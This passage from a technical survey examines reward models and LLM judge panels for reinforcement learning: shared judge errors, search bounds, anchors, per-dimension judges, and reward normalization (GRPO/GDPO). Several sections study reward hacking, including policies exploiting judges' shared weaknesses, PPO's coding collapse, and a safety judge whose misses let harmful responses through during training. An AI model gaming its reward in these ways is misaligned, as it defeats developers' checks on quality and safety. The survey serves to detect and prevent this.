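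*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which uses agreement between models to check answers to science problems, reports a real case of models sharing an error. Four models all gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ/mol, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ/g. The error is mild, but all four models made it because they followed the convention of reporting the quantity per mole. On six problems, the whole panel agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Four of those answers were genuine errors, and each came from a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared.

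Some methods find shared errors without labels by making an assumption about what the judges have in common. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns of variation that several judges share. It assumes that the strongest pattern is quality, and treats patterns that are weaker or confined to a few judges as confounders, such as a bias towards long answers. The method reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. It fails if the strongest shared pattern is itself a bias, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when developers doubt the assumption. Training could make the assumption false, because a policy that has learned to exploit a shared weakness may produce outputs that differ more in how far they exploit it than in how good they are.

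Logic can also reveal some shared errors without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests models on a claim and its complement, exactly one of which is true. If two models accept both, each has made an error. But the test misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent and look just like agreement on the truth.

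### How much a search can exploit

A shared error would matter less if training treated all outputs alike. Instead it favours the outputs with the highest scores, and those are disproportionately the ones that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab analyze the simplest case, in which a generator produces *K* candidates for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. Leaving aside the judges' offsets, they prove that the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

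$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where *v* is the error variance of the average score and log is the natural logarithm. The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error among the *K* candidates. That maximum grows with *K*, but slowly, because extreme errors are rare. The theorem requires that they be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance *v*, a stronger condition than knowing the variance.

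For 16 candidates, log *K* is about 2.77. The table gives the bound for the two panels above. It also gives the average overrating when errors are normally distributed, calculated with a formula that Arbuzov states for picking the best of several items.

| Panel | *v* | Upper bound | Average if all candidates are equally good | Average if true quality has variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0.25 | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
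| Judges with a shared error | 1.01 | 2.37 | 1.77 | 1.26 |

Typical overrating is well below the bound, especially when some candidates really are better than others and win partly on merit. Searching more candidates raises both bounds, but slowly. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises each by 41%. Adding judges helps only where their errors are independent. Going from four judges to 16 halves the independent panel's bound to 0.59, but lowers the other panel's only from 2.37 to 2.36.

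Overrating alone does not necessarily hurt the policy, since a judge that inflates every score equally still picks the best output. Afrin and Shihab therefore also bound the loss in true quality compared with the best available candidate. The average loss is at most twice the figure above, or 2.35 for the independent panel and 4.73 for the panel with a shared error.

The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning. Its guarantee holds when a generator adapts to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors stay centered on zero and within the same limits whatever the search has found so far. Repeated updates can break that condition by moving the policy towards outputs that the judges score less reliably. The value of *v* measured at the start of training may then be too low, which would make the bound based on it too optimistic.

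### Checking the judges from outside

To measure an error that the judges share, developers have to compare the judges' scores with something else. They can rarely observe true quality, so they use a stand-in, such as a human rating or the score of a stronger model that isn't part of the reward. Afrin and Shihab call this stand-in an anchor. An anchor has its own errors, which distort the measurement.

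The anchor's reading is *q* + η, where η is its error. Subtracting this reading from a judge's score leaves the judge's error minus η. The same η is subtracted for every judge, so the anchor's noise looks exactly like an error the judges share. If η has variance τ², it adds τ² to the apparent error variance of the panel's average but doesn't change the disagreement between judges. A developer could therefore blame a good panel for the anchor's noise.

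The remedy is to use two anchors. For each output, we subtract each anchor's score from the panel's average and multiply the two differences. We then average these products across outputs. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the anchors' errors cancel in this average and leave the panel's true error variance. In a simulation with 200,000 errors and a true variance of 0.625, one anchor with noise variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

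Independence is hard to achieve. If both anchors overrate glossy images just as the judges do, the subtraction removes the shared error along with the true quality. For the united panel in the first table, the method would then give an error variance of 0.01 instead of 1.01. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge, rather than two closely related language models. Arbuzov similarly suggests having judges repeatedly score cases with known answers. Repetition separates a judge's random variation from its lasting bias, the known answers separate that bias from true quality, and comparing judges case by case shows what they have in common.

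If developers have people check only the outputs on which judges disagree, they will miss those that every judge overrates. Afrin and Shihab advise measuring the judges' error against an independent anchor, comparing it with their disagreement, and looking for outputs with low disagreement and high error.

### Simulated and real panels

Afrin and Shihab first tested the search bounds on artificial scores. They ran 50,000 prompts for each of 120 combinations, varying the number of judges from one to eight, the number of candidates from two to 32, and the correlation between errors from 0 to 0.9. Average overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss in true quality never exceeded 12%. They drew the errors from the normal distribution that the theory allows, so these results confirm the algebra and the code but don't test whether the bounds hold for real judges.

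Their audits of real reward models used five judges: three versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma model and one Mistral model. In one audit, two small language models each generated up to 32 answers per prompt, and a held-out Llama-based reward model served as the anchor. A panel of four judges was worth only about 1.5 independent ones. Going from one judge to four reduced overrating of the best of 32 answers from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 respectively. These comparisons are weak evidence about panel size because each size used particular judges, and noise in the single anchor may have made the judges' errors look more alike than they were.

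A better-controlled audit used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers, so an answer's true quality was whether it was correct. The researchers tested all 31 combinations of the five judges. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and it overrated the answers it chose by less.

They then compared six ways of combining the five scores on 120 test problems. The 32 candidates included at least one correct answer for 44 of the problems. The plain average chose a correct answer for 12 of them, and the single judge that had done best on separate data chose one for nine. Taking the minimum, subtracting a penalty for disagreement, and weighting the judges by how their errors varied together each reached 13, while Zhao and colleagues' method reached 11. None of the differences from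 the plain average is statistically reliable. The result fits the theory, in which a disagreement penalty cannot detect errors all the judges share, but with so few correct answers the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The audits also show that good anchors are hard to find. Two anchors, held-out reward models from different families, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, meaning they tended to rank the answers in opposite orders. The anchors themselves may therefore need checking on open-ended tasks, which is where developers most need learned judges. Afrin and Shihab derived a statistical guarantee for anchors that was valid but ruled out nothing with the 80 pairs of answers they tried. They estimate that a useful version would take about 100,000 pairs.

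Finally, they tested whether disagreement could guide the choice of training data. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference pairs, choosing the prompts either by highest disagreement or at random. In three repetitions, the model trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher with a held-out judge by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the results are consistent with both a real benefit and none.

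### When the judges score different qualities

The analysis above covers only redundant judges, but most composite rewards use complementary ones. Afrin and Shihab do not extend their model to complementary judges, so what follows is an inference from it, not a published theorem.

With one judge for each dimension, there is no longer a single *q*. The safety judge's score is true safety plus an error, the aesthetic judge's score is true beauty plus an error, and so on. Suppose the scores are on a common scale, the offsets are gone, and the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true qualities. Then

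$$\text{expected spread of the scores} = \text{spread of the true qualities} + \text{expected spread of the errors}$$

The earlier image scored 0.55 for safety, 0.90 for fidelity and 0.95 for aesthetics. This spread is entirely a real trade-off if all three judges are right, and entirely error if the image deserves 0.80 on every dimension, but the scores are the same in both cases. The identification problem is worse here than with redundant judges, whose disagreement at least reveals their individual errors. With one judge per dimension, developers can divide each judge's score between quality and error in any way, separately for each judge, and still match the observed scores.

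In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item lists, then calculated a standard coefficient of how consistently the ten verdicts went together. On 180 answers, the coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only the set of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The pattern across criteria depended mostly on the answers, so it could not show how good the judge was.

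A small spread across dimensions isn't reassuring either. An image may score well on everything because it is good, or because one model judged every dimension and a favorable overall impression raised all the scores. Researchers who study human grading call the second case a halo effect. Sunkavalli found that asking a model to score each dimension of an essay in a separate call roughly halved the study's median halo measure, from 0.31 to 0.16. Some correlation between scores should remain, since good writers tend to be good at several things.

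Penalizing spread across dimensions therefore has a different effect from penalizing disagreement within one. It lowers the reward for an image that is excellent in one respect and merely good in others, even if every judge is perfect. Developers may want that, for the same reason that they might reward the minimum score, but the penalty then favors balanced outputs rather than guarding against unreliable judges. Conflicts between dimensions also become more common as a reward gains components. In tool-calling experiments, *GD²PO* (2026) found more of them early in training with three rewards than with two.

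Spread across dimensions does reveal one kind of uncertainty, about the weights. Moving 0.1 of the weight from safety to aesthetics raises the total of the image above by 0.04 but doesn't change the total of an image that scores 0.80 on everything. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, prove a general version for judges that weigh the interests of several people, where unstable weights add variance to the total in proportion to the variance of the individual scores. The same algebra applies to qualities. Developers can remove this added variance by fixing the weights before scoring, though they can still choose the wrong ones.

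To tell trade-offs from errors, developers need either outside labels or more than one judge per dimension. Suppose two judges score each dimension of the same image.

| Case | Safety | Fidelity | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety judges agree | 0.54 and 0.56 | 0.89 and 0.91 | 0.94 and 0.96 |
| The safety judges disagree | 0.30 and 0.80 | 0.89 and 0.91 | 0.94 and 0.96 |

The averages for the three dimensions are 0.55, 0.90 and 0.95 in both cases, so the spread across dimensions is identical. If the safety judges agree, the low safety score seems to reflect a real weakness of the image, but if they disagree, 0.55 is the midpoint between two conflicting scores. A developer then has reason to consult a third judge before the score affects training.

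Extra judges still cannot expose an error that all the safety judges share. Using different models helps if each one scores every dimension. A model that inflates all its scores for glossy images would then stand out from the others, unless they had the same weakness. Psychologists have used this crossed design since the 1950s to separate the traits they want to measure from the quirks of their tests. Finding an error common to every model requires outside labels, with a separate label for each dimension. A person's overall rating of the image could show that the total score was too high, but not whether the safety, fidelity or aesthetic judge caused the error.

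## Tests on labelled data: how accurate and how independent the judges are

Judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, so researchers also test judges on outputs that people have labeled. These tests show how accurate a judge is on each quality and, when several judges score the same outputs, how often they make the same mistakes. Few of these tests compare separate judges for separate qualities. More often, they test one network with several heads, small output layers that each score one quality.

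### Accuracy by dimension

In *MJ-VIDEO*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,421 pairs of generated videos and had people rate each video on 28 criteria, grouped into five aspects: alignment with the prompt, safety, fineness (visual detail), coherence and consistency over time, and bias and fairness. The team trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

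The model is a mixture of experts, a network in which gates decide how much each part contributes. It turns the prompt and video into a single vector, from which it computes 28 criterion scores and two sets of weights. The overall score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i \sum_{t \in U_i} g_t f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the score on criterion *t*, $g_t$ is that criterion's weight within its aspect, $U_i$ is the set of criteria in aspect *i*, and $a_i$ is the weight of the aspect. The gates might give more weight to coherence for a sports video and to safety for a cartoon. A single model gives every video all 28 scores, so the routing affects only how much each score counts.

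| Aspect | Good/bad labels correct (%) | F1 (%) | Preferred video identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 78.4 | 71.2 | 79.1 |
| Safety | 87.5 | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| Fineness | 68.6 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| Coherence and consistency | 95.4 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| Bias and fairness | 86.9 | 56.0 | 69.2 |

The last column matters most for training, because GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt. On fineness and coherence, the model did only modestly better than chance. The fairness figure may come from as few as 13 pairs, since it and several rival models' scores are exact multiples of 1/13.

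Accuracy can be misleading for coherence because few of the videos had coherence faults, so a judge could be right most of the time by calling nearly everything good. F1 combines the share of a label's cases that the judge finds with how often it is right when it uses that label, and here it is averaged over "good" and "bad". If a judge finds none of the faulty videos, its F1 is *a* / (1 + *a*), where *a* is its accuracy. For sudden background changes, the reported accuracy is 98.40% and the F1 is 49.60%, which matches the formula. The scores also match it for four more of the seven coherence criteria, and for gender and education under bias and fairness, so the model apparently caught no faults on any of these criteria.

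"Bias and fairness" also has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier examples of doctors and surgeons. Its criteria cover whether the people in one video match what the caption leads viewers to expect, so this score could not replace a measure of balance across a set of outputs.

On overall preference, the model picked the right video in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 58.5% for the next best model, VideoScore. On GenAI-Bench, a separate dataset, its lead was smaller, at 70.3% to 69.1%. To test the routing, Tong and colleagues replaced each gated layer with a plain one. Without the gated criterion layer, average F1 fell by more than a third, although average accuracy barely changed. Without the gated aspect layer, accuracy on overall preference fell by a relative 5% or so. But the plain versions produced only aspect scores or only an overall score, so they also could not be trained on the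 finer labels. The experiment therefore supports the design as a whole but doesn't show how much the gates themselves contribute.

Zhou and colleagues built the image judge LLaVA-Reward with one swappable adapter per dimension. Each adapter learns from its own data, so LLaVA-Reward comes closer to a set of separate judges. They tested it on MJ-Bench, which has a set of image pairs for each dimension. The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge ranked correctly, excluding ties.

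| Judge | What it learned to score | Prompt match | Safety | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | General preference | 64.6 | 42.2 | 89.6 |
| HPS-v2.1 | General preference | 70.1 | 41.3 | 93.5 |
| ImageReward | General preference | 64.7 | 38.7 | 81.8 |
| Aesthetics predictor | Attractiveness | 52.7 | 53.6 | 92.5 |
| LLaVA-Reward (4.2 billion parameters) | Each dimension separately | 66.2 | 92.1 | 91.2 |

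All three general-preference models ranked the less safe image higher more than half the time. A developer who relied on any of them alone would reward unsafe images on prompts like these. Safety is the clearest case in the table for a dedicated judge, though much of that judge's advantage must come from training on safety labels, which the general models were not trained on. On prompt match and artifacts, HPS-v2.1 did slightly better than the dedicated adapters.

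GPT-4o's accuracy on safety pairs was 100% when ties were excluded but only 35.3% when they counted as failures. LLaVA-Reward's fell from 92.1% to 55.2%. Ties matter because a judge that gives every image in a group the same score gives GRPO no training signal, even if it never ranks a pair incorrectly.

Giving LLaVA-Reward's scoring layer direct access to early image features raised its safety accuracy from 39.7% to 55.2%, counting ties as failures, but lowered its accuracy on prompt match from 68.2% to 66.1%. This result modestly supports letting judges differ in design as well as in training data.

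General-purpose models can also fail at checks that people find easy. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, rendered 3D human bodies with either normal or impossible joint positions. A human evaluator classified 78.2% correctly, while GPT-4o scored 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, about the same as guessing. The models often called ordinary poses such as running or kicking a ball impossible. They were better at judging whether one object was above, below or beside another, scoring 75.2% and 71.0%, but the human scored 99%. These models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. A developer would still need to test each dimension, since the models' accuracy on object positions was a poor guide to their accuracy on anatomy.

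The same researchers tested whether models weigh the attributes of an image as people do. More than 40 people compared pairs of images on six attributes and overall. Their overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, which is whether the requested objects appear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings, however, correlated closely with object adherence. These correlations don't directly measure how much weight each attribute receives, since attributes can rise and fall together for other reasons, but they suggest that a holistic judge implicitly weights attributes in its own way, which may differ from how people weight them.

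### Weighting rules by the spread of their scores

It makes sense to give less reliable judges less weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, found a possible sign of unreliability that developers can calculate without human labels. They had a language model score the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding discrimination. For each rule they calculated the entropy of its scores, which is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. They then checked how often each rule gave the higher score to the response that people preferred.

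Rules with higher entropy predicted human preference less well. The correlation between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. The researchers turned this into a weight for each rule:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of rule *k*'s scores and τ, which they set to 2, controls how strongly the weights differ. With only two rules, of entropy 1 and 2, the weights would be 0.62 and 0.38.

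They applied these weights to a single 8-billion-parameter reward model with one head per rule. On the safety tasks in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with weights from a trained gate. Almost all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The other four changed by two points or less. With a different base model, the score rose more, from 77.7% to 83.1%.

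Entropy measures how spread out a rule's scores are, not how accurate they are. Li and colleagues suggest that high-entropy scores resemble random guesses, which may be true of these ten rules but need not be true of others. A rule that gave every response the same score would have zero entropy and receive the largest weight, though it could not rank anything, while a rule with evenly spread scores might rank every response correctly. Their supporting theorem doesn't settle the question, because they define a maximally entropic rule as one that fails to score better responses higher. Part of the improvement may come from offsetting the extra influence that widely spread scores have on a sum.

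When a reward combines complementary judges, agreement with overall preference can be a misleading measure of each judge's accuracy. A privacy rule could detect every breach of privacy and still predict overall preference badly, because most response pairs have nothing to do with privacy. Reducing its weight would then improve agreement with overall preference but weaken privacy protection. To find out whether a specialized judge is reliable, developers need labels for the quality it evaluates.

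### Checking a safety judge before training

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the direction of a judge's mistakes. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, propose a four-stage method for checking that direction before and during training. They tried it on Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability *p*. Here, *p* is the probability that a chatbot's response meaningfully helps someone cause harm.

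The team first fixes the question's wording and a confidence threshold. Confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, and the threshold is the lowest value for which verdicts at or above it are at least 95% accurate on 100 labeled examples. Jev's threshold was 0.93. Developers can send any verdict with confidence below the threshold to a stronger judge.

In offline tests against human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Errors that all run in one direction are worrying in a reward because they reward the policy for a specific kind of harmful response. A stronger backup judge would not help with these 30, since it receives only the cases where Jev's confidence is low. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but it sent 63% of all responses to the backup.

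The remaining stages are a training run that uses the judge as a reward, while other judges track how much harmful output that judge passes, and a human audit of outputs from the end of training. The developers repeat the relevant stages when the judge changes. Rescoring all 4,324 offline examples with a new version of Jev cost $0.14 and found 29 confident misses, so the update had not removed the weakness. Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance and derived the other pass criteria from this case, so the protocol still needs a test on a judge they did not use to develop it.

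### Overall scores and separate dimensions

One network can learn both to judge an answer as a whole and to score its specific qualities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, gave a language model two heads. One learned overall preference from pairs of answers, and the other learned to predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

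Each head did better than a similar model trained for its task alone. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the average of the attribute scores rose from 66.0% to 79.9% accuracy on RewardBench. With a smaller base model, the overall-preference head rose from 64.2% to 71.0%. Attribute ratings are expensive and scarce, so the attribute head plausibly benefits from what the shared network learns from plentiful preference pairs. But each joint model also saw more data than the model it was compared with. The experiment therefore shows that the two kinds of labels can help each other, but it doesn't show whether they help more than additional labels of the same kind would.

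Combining two fully separate models worked less well. When the researchers averaged an overall-preference model with a weak attribute model, the combination was worse at choosing the best of many answers than the overall-preference model alone. Adding a judge without checking its accuracy can therefore make a reward worse. The theory behind the joint model also assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference. This is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness but less so for safety, as the general preference models' results on unsafe images show.

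*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. Its model, VL-MDR, judges written answers to questions about images, not generated images. It uses the question to predict which three of 21 dimensions, such as object counting or harmful content, matter most, then scores the answer on those three and takes a weighted average. The researchers trained five versions of the model on the same 200,000 examples to see which parts of the design helped.

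| Version | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 64.55 |
| Seven broad dimensions | 67.12 |
| 21 dimensions, without labels for which answer is better on each | 68.72 |
| 21 dimensions, without selecting the relevant ones | 69.77 |
| Full model | 70.81 |

Splitting the score helped even when the model had no labels showing which answer was better on each dimension. Adding those labels brought a further two points, and selecting the relevant dimensions accounted for about one point. Accuracy peaked when the model used three dimensions, but the training data had three dimension labels per example, so three may be the best number only for this dataset.

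Models with good overall accuracy could still do poorly on individual dimensions. On the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, VL-MDR was 51.2% accurate, while MM-RLHF-Reward, a rival that outputs a single score, was 92.9% accurate. On another benchmark's safety questions, VL-MDR led 81.3% to 68.8%. A developer choosing a safety judge would learn little from either model's overall ranking.

VL-MDR's gate takes only the question as input, so during training the policy cannot change the weights by changing its answer. The gates in MJ-VIDEO also take the video as input, so a policy trained against them could in principle learn to make videos that shift weight away from the aspects on which they score badly. Neither study tested for this.

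### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far redundant judges share their errors. Nine language models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, and then applied the same formula for effective panel size as Arbuzov:

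$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the first five were equivalent to 1.96. Adding more similar judges would never raise this number above 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. The comparison slightly favors the best judge, because Kohli identified it from the same labels, which developers don't have when they choose a judge. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random. But nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached roughly 94%. More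 sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and that figure, even with access to the correct answers.

In Kohli's data, disagreement among the nine judges picked out the harder items, where their verdicts were less reliable. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them (90.9%). On the 681 items where they disagreed, the majority was right only about 63% of the time. But agreement was much weaker evidence of a correct verdict than the number of judges would suggest. Independent judges this accurate would almost never be unanimously wrong, yet these nine were wrong together 29 times.

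Some of the apparent shared error may come from the labels. People often disagree about these sentences, and when the majority verdict is debatable, several judges can be marked wrong for the same defensible answer. To account for difficulty, Kohli grouped items by how much the human annotators disagreed, but this explained only 6.8% of the accuracy gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. A test on RewardBench's preference pairs also gave an effective panel size of 2.0.

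The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. By the same formula, their average error correlation was about 0.21, roughly half of what Kohli found. This difference is a reason to measure each panel's error correlation instead of using another panel's figure.

Safety judges also miss many of the same harmful responses. Lee and colleagues took the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently judged safe and ran them through two other safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of them, compared with about three if its errors had been independent of Jev's, and WildGuard missed 16. Adding either classifier would still have caught about half of Jev's confident misses. That may justify using a second judge in a safety reward, provided that developers don't treat agreement between the two as proof of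 safety.

### Halo effects between dimensions

All of these panels consist of redundant judges. With complementary judges, the worry is a halo effect, where an attractive image might get undeserved credit for following the prompt or for being safe. The policy could then raise several scores by improving only the image's looks.

The MJ-Bench results are somewhat reassuring about separately trained scorers. The aesthetics predictor ranked images on prompt match and safety only slightly better than chance, so a judge of attractiveness does not automatically reward those qualities. But it was right 92.5% of the time on artifacts, so a composite with both an aesthetic judge and an artifact judge may count much the same thing twice and give visual polish more weight than the developers intended. Because the test covers only what an aesthetic scorer picks up, it cannot show whether attractiveness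 sways a safety judge.

Parthasarathy and colleagues measured how scores for different attributes correlate when the same rater gives them all. Human ratings of composition correlated with those of object adherence, and ratings of anatomy correlated more weakly with those of artifacts. GPT-4o's ratings for different attributes had very little correlation. This may mean that GPT-4o has less of a halo effect than people, but noise could produce the same pattern, because random errors weaken the correlations between attributes and GPT-4o's attribute ratings correlated with human ones at only 0.34 to 0.50. The human correlations are also ambiguous, since each image pair had one rater, whose general impression may have influenced every rating.

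The data behind VL-MDR show much stronger agreement across dimensions. For 64.3% of about 414,000 examples, the model judges' verdicts on all three relevant dimensions matched their overall verdict. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the annotations are reliable. But the judges gave their dimension verdicts and overall verdict in response to the same prompt, so a general impression of the answers could also have produced this consistency.

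To test directly whether attractiveness affects the fidelity score, researchers could take an image with a known mistake, such as a missing object, improve only its lighting and color, and see whether the score rises. They could run the same test on a safety judge with an unsafe image. Until developers have such results for their own judges, asking for each score in a separate call, as Sunkavalli did with essays, is a sensible precaution.

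### What fixed test sets miss

Nobody has optimized the outputs in a labeled test set to fool the judge, so training may lead the policy to kinds of mistakes that were rare or absent in the test. Lee and colleagues provide a clear example because they used the same judge, Jev, in two forms of reward. The first was 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability Jev assigned to the response being harmful. The second was 1 if *p* was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

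On harmful prompts, Jev confidently passed some responses that another safety model judged harmful. With the probability as the reward, the share of such responses fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In the main run it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. With the all-or-nothing reward, it rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Jev's offline accuracy was the same in both cases, so it could not have been used to predict the difference. A standard benchmark of harmful requests would not have revealed the problem either, because the all-or-nothing reward still lowered the policy's overall rate of harmful answers on it, from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

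Even during training, these measurements depend on which judge does the checking. When people audited responses from two of the runs that used the probability, they labeled only 13.3% of the suspected confident misses as harmful, and the two annotators often disagreed. Ten responses that Jev had confidently passed received a final human label of harmful. The backup judge, GPT-4o-mini, caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one.

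## Training experiments on weights, normalization and gates

Lee and colleagues got opposite results from one judge by changing only how its score entered the reward. Developers who combine several judges must also set the weights, decide when to normalize the scores, and decide whether a low score on one dimension should block the reward for another. Researchers have compared these options in controlled training runs, mostly with language models on tasks where a program can check the answers.

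### Meta's mixture of judges, 2024

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test that is now mainly of historical interest. The test used Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO) to train Llama 3.0 70B on five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, user engagement, and harmful requests. CGPO uses three reward models, one of which covers the first three tasks. The task determines which reward model and which judges score an output, so CGPO routes by prompt rather than by dimension.

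The judges only pass or fail an output. Rules check exact instructions and mathematical answers, unit tests check code, and language models look for needless refusals, false claims and unsafe content. An output that fails any of its task's judges counts as a violation. In one version of the method, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}}) & \text{if the output passes every judge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

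where $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ is again the estimated probability that people would prefer the output to a reference answer. A persuasive but wrong solution to a mathematics problem therefore earns nothing, however much the reward model likes it.

The researchers compared CGPO with PPO, the standard algorithm at the time. They ran PPO with a single reward model for all tasks and no judges.

| Test (%) | Before | PPO | CGPO |
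|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult requests | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 |
| IFEval, exact instructions | 75 | 81 | 83 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| HumanEval, code, no examples in the prompt | 15 | 0.6 | 76 |
| HumanEval, four examples in the prompt | 70 | 66 | 71 |
| Unsafe answers (lower is better) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Needless refusals (lower is better) | 16 | 12 | 4 |

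PPO's coding score collapsed when the prompt contained no examples. Its score on MBPP, another coding test, fell in the same way, from 51% to 0.2%. Xu and colleagues call this severe reward hacking. But the policy could still program when the prompt included four examples, so the problem may have been the form of its answers rather than a loss of skill. CGPO avoided the collapse and refused fewer harmless requests, but it also gave more unsafe answers.

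The table compares two packages that differ in reward models, judges and algorithm. Another run better isolates the effect of the judges. When the researchers removed all the judges but kept the rest of CGPO, zero-shot coding scores began to fall after about 180 updates, much as they had under PPO. The judges therefore prevented the collapse, and the relevant judge for code was a set of unit tests.

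The training algorithm also affected the results. With the same judges and reward models, another version of CGPO, which trains only on the best passing answer to each prompt, scored 43.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Its gain over the CGPO version in the table is far larger than the gap between that version and PPO. Later researchers mostly replaced these algorithms with GRPO, which raised a new question about when to normalize the scores.

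### Normalizing before or after adding

The usual way to use GRPO with several rewards is to add them and then normalize the total within each group. *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), shows that this can erase differences between groups. Suppose the policy generates two answers to a question and two yes-or-no rewards score each answer. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, normalization gives both groups the same values, even though the better answer in the second group earns both rewards.

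If two answers have totals of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71 (dividing by one less than the number of answers), so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. For totals of 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Training therefore reinforces the better answer equally in both cases, even though it succeeds on two counts in the second case and only one in the first.

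GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order of the steps:

1. Normalize each reward separately within the group.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Normalize these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

When the totals are 0 and 1, the answers differ on only one reward, which contributes −0.71 and 0.71, while the tied reward contributes nothing. When the totals are 0 and 2, the answers differ on both rewards. Each contributes −0.71 and 0.71, so the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. The third step rescales the sums but keeps the difference between the groups.

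Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO recovers a signal when three answers each earn a total of 1, the first two from one reward and the third from the other. This doesn't hold when the two rewards have equal weights. The normalized scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so they cancel. With three or more rewards, the normalized scores need not cancel when the totals are equal.

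### Results on tools, mathematics and code

In the tool-use experiment, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools. One reward checked whether the output had the required format, and the other compared the tool calls with the correct ones. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
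| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

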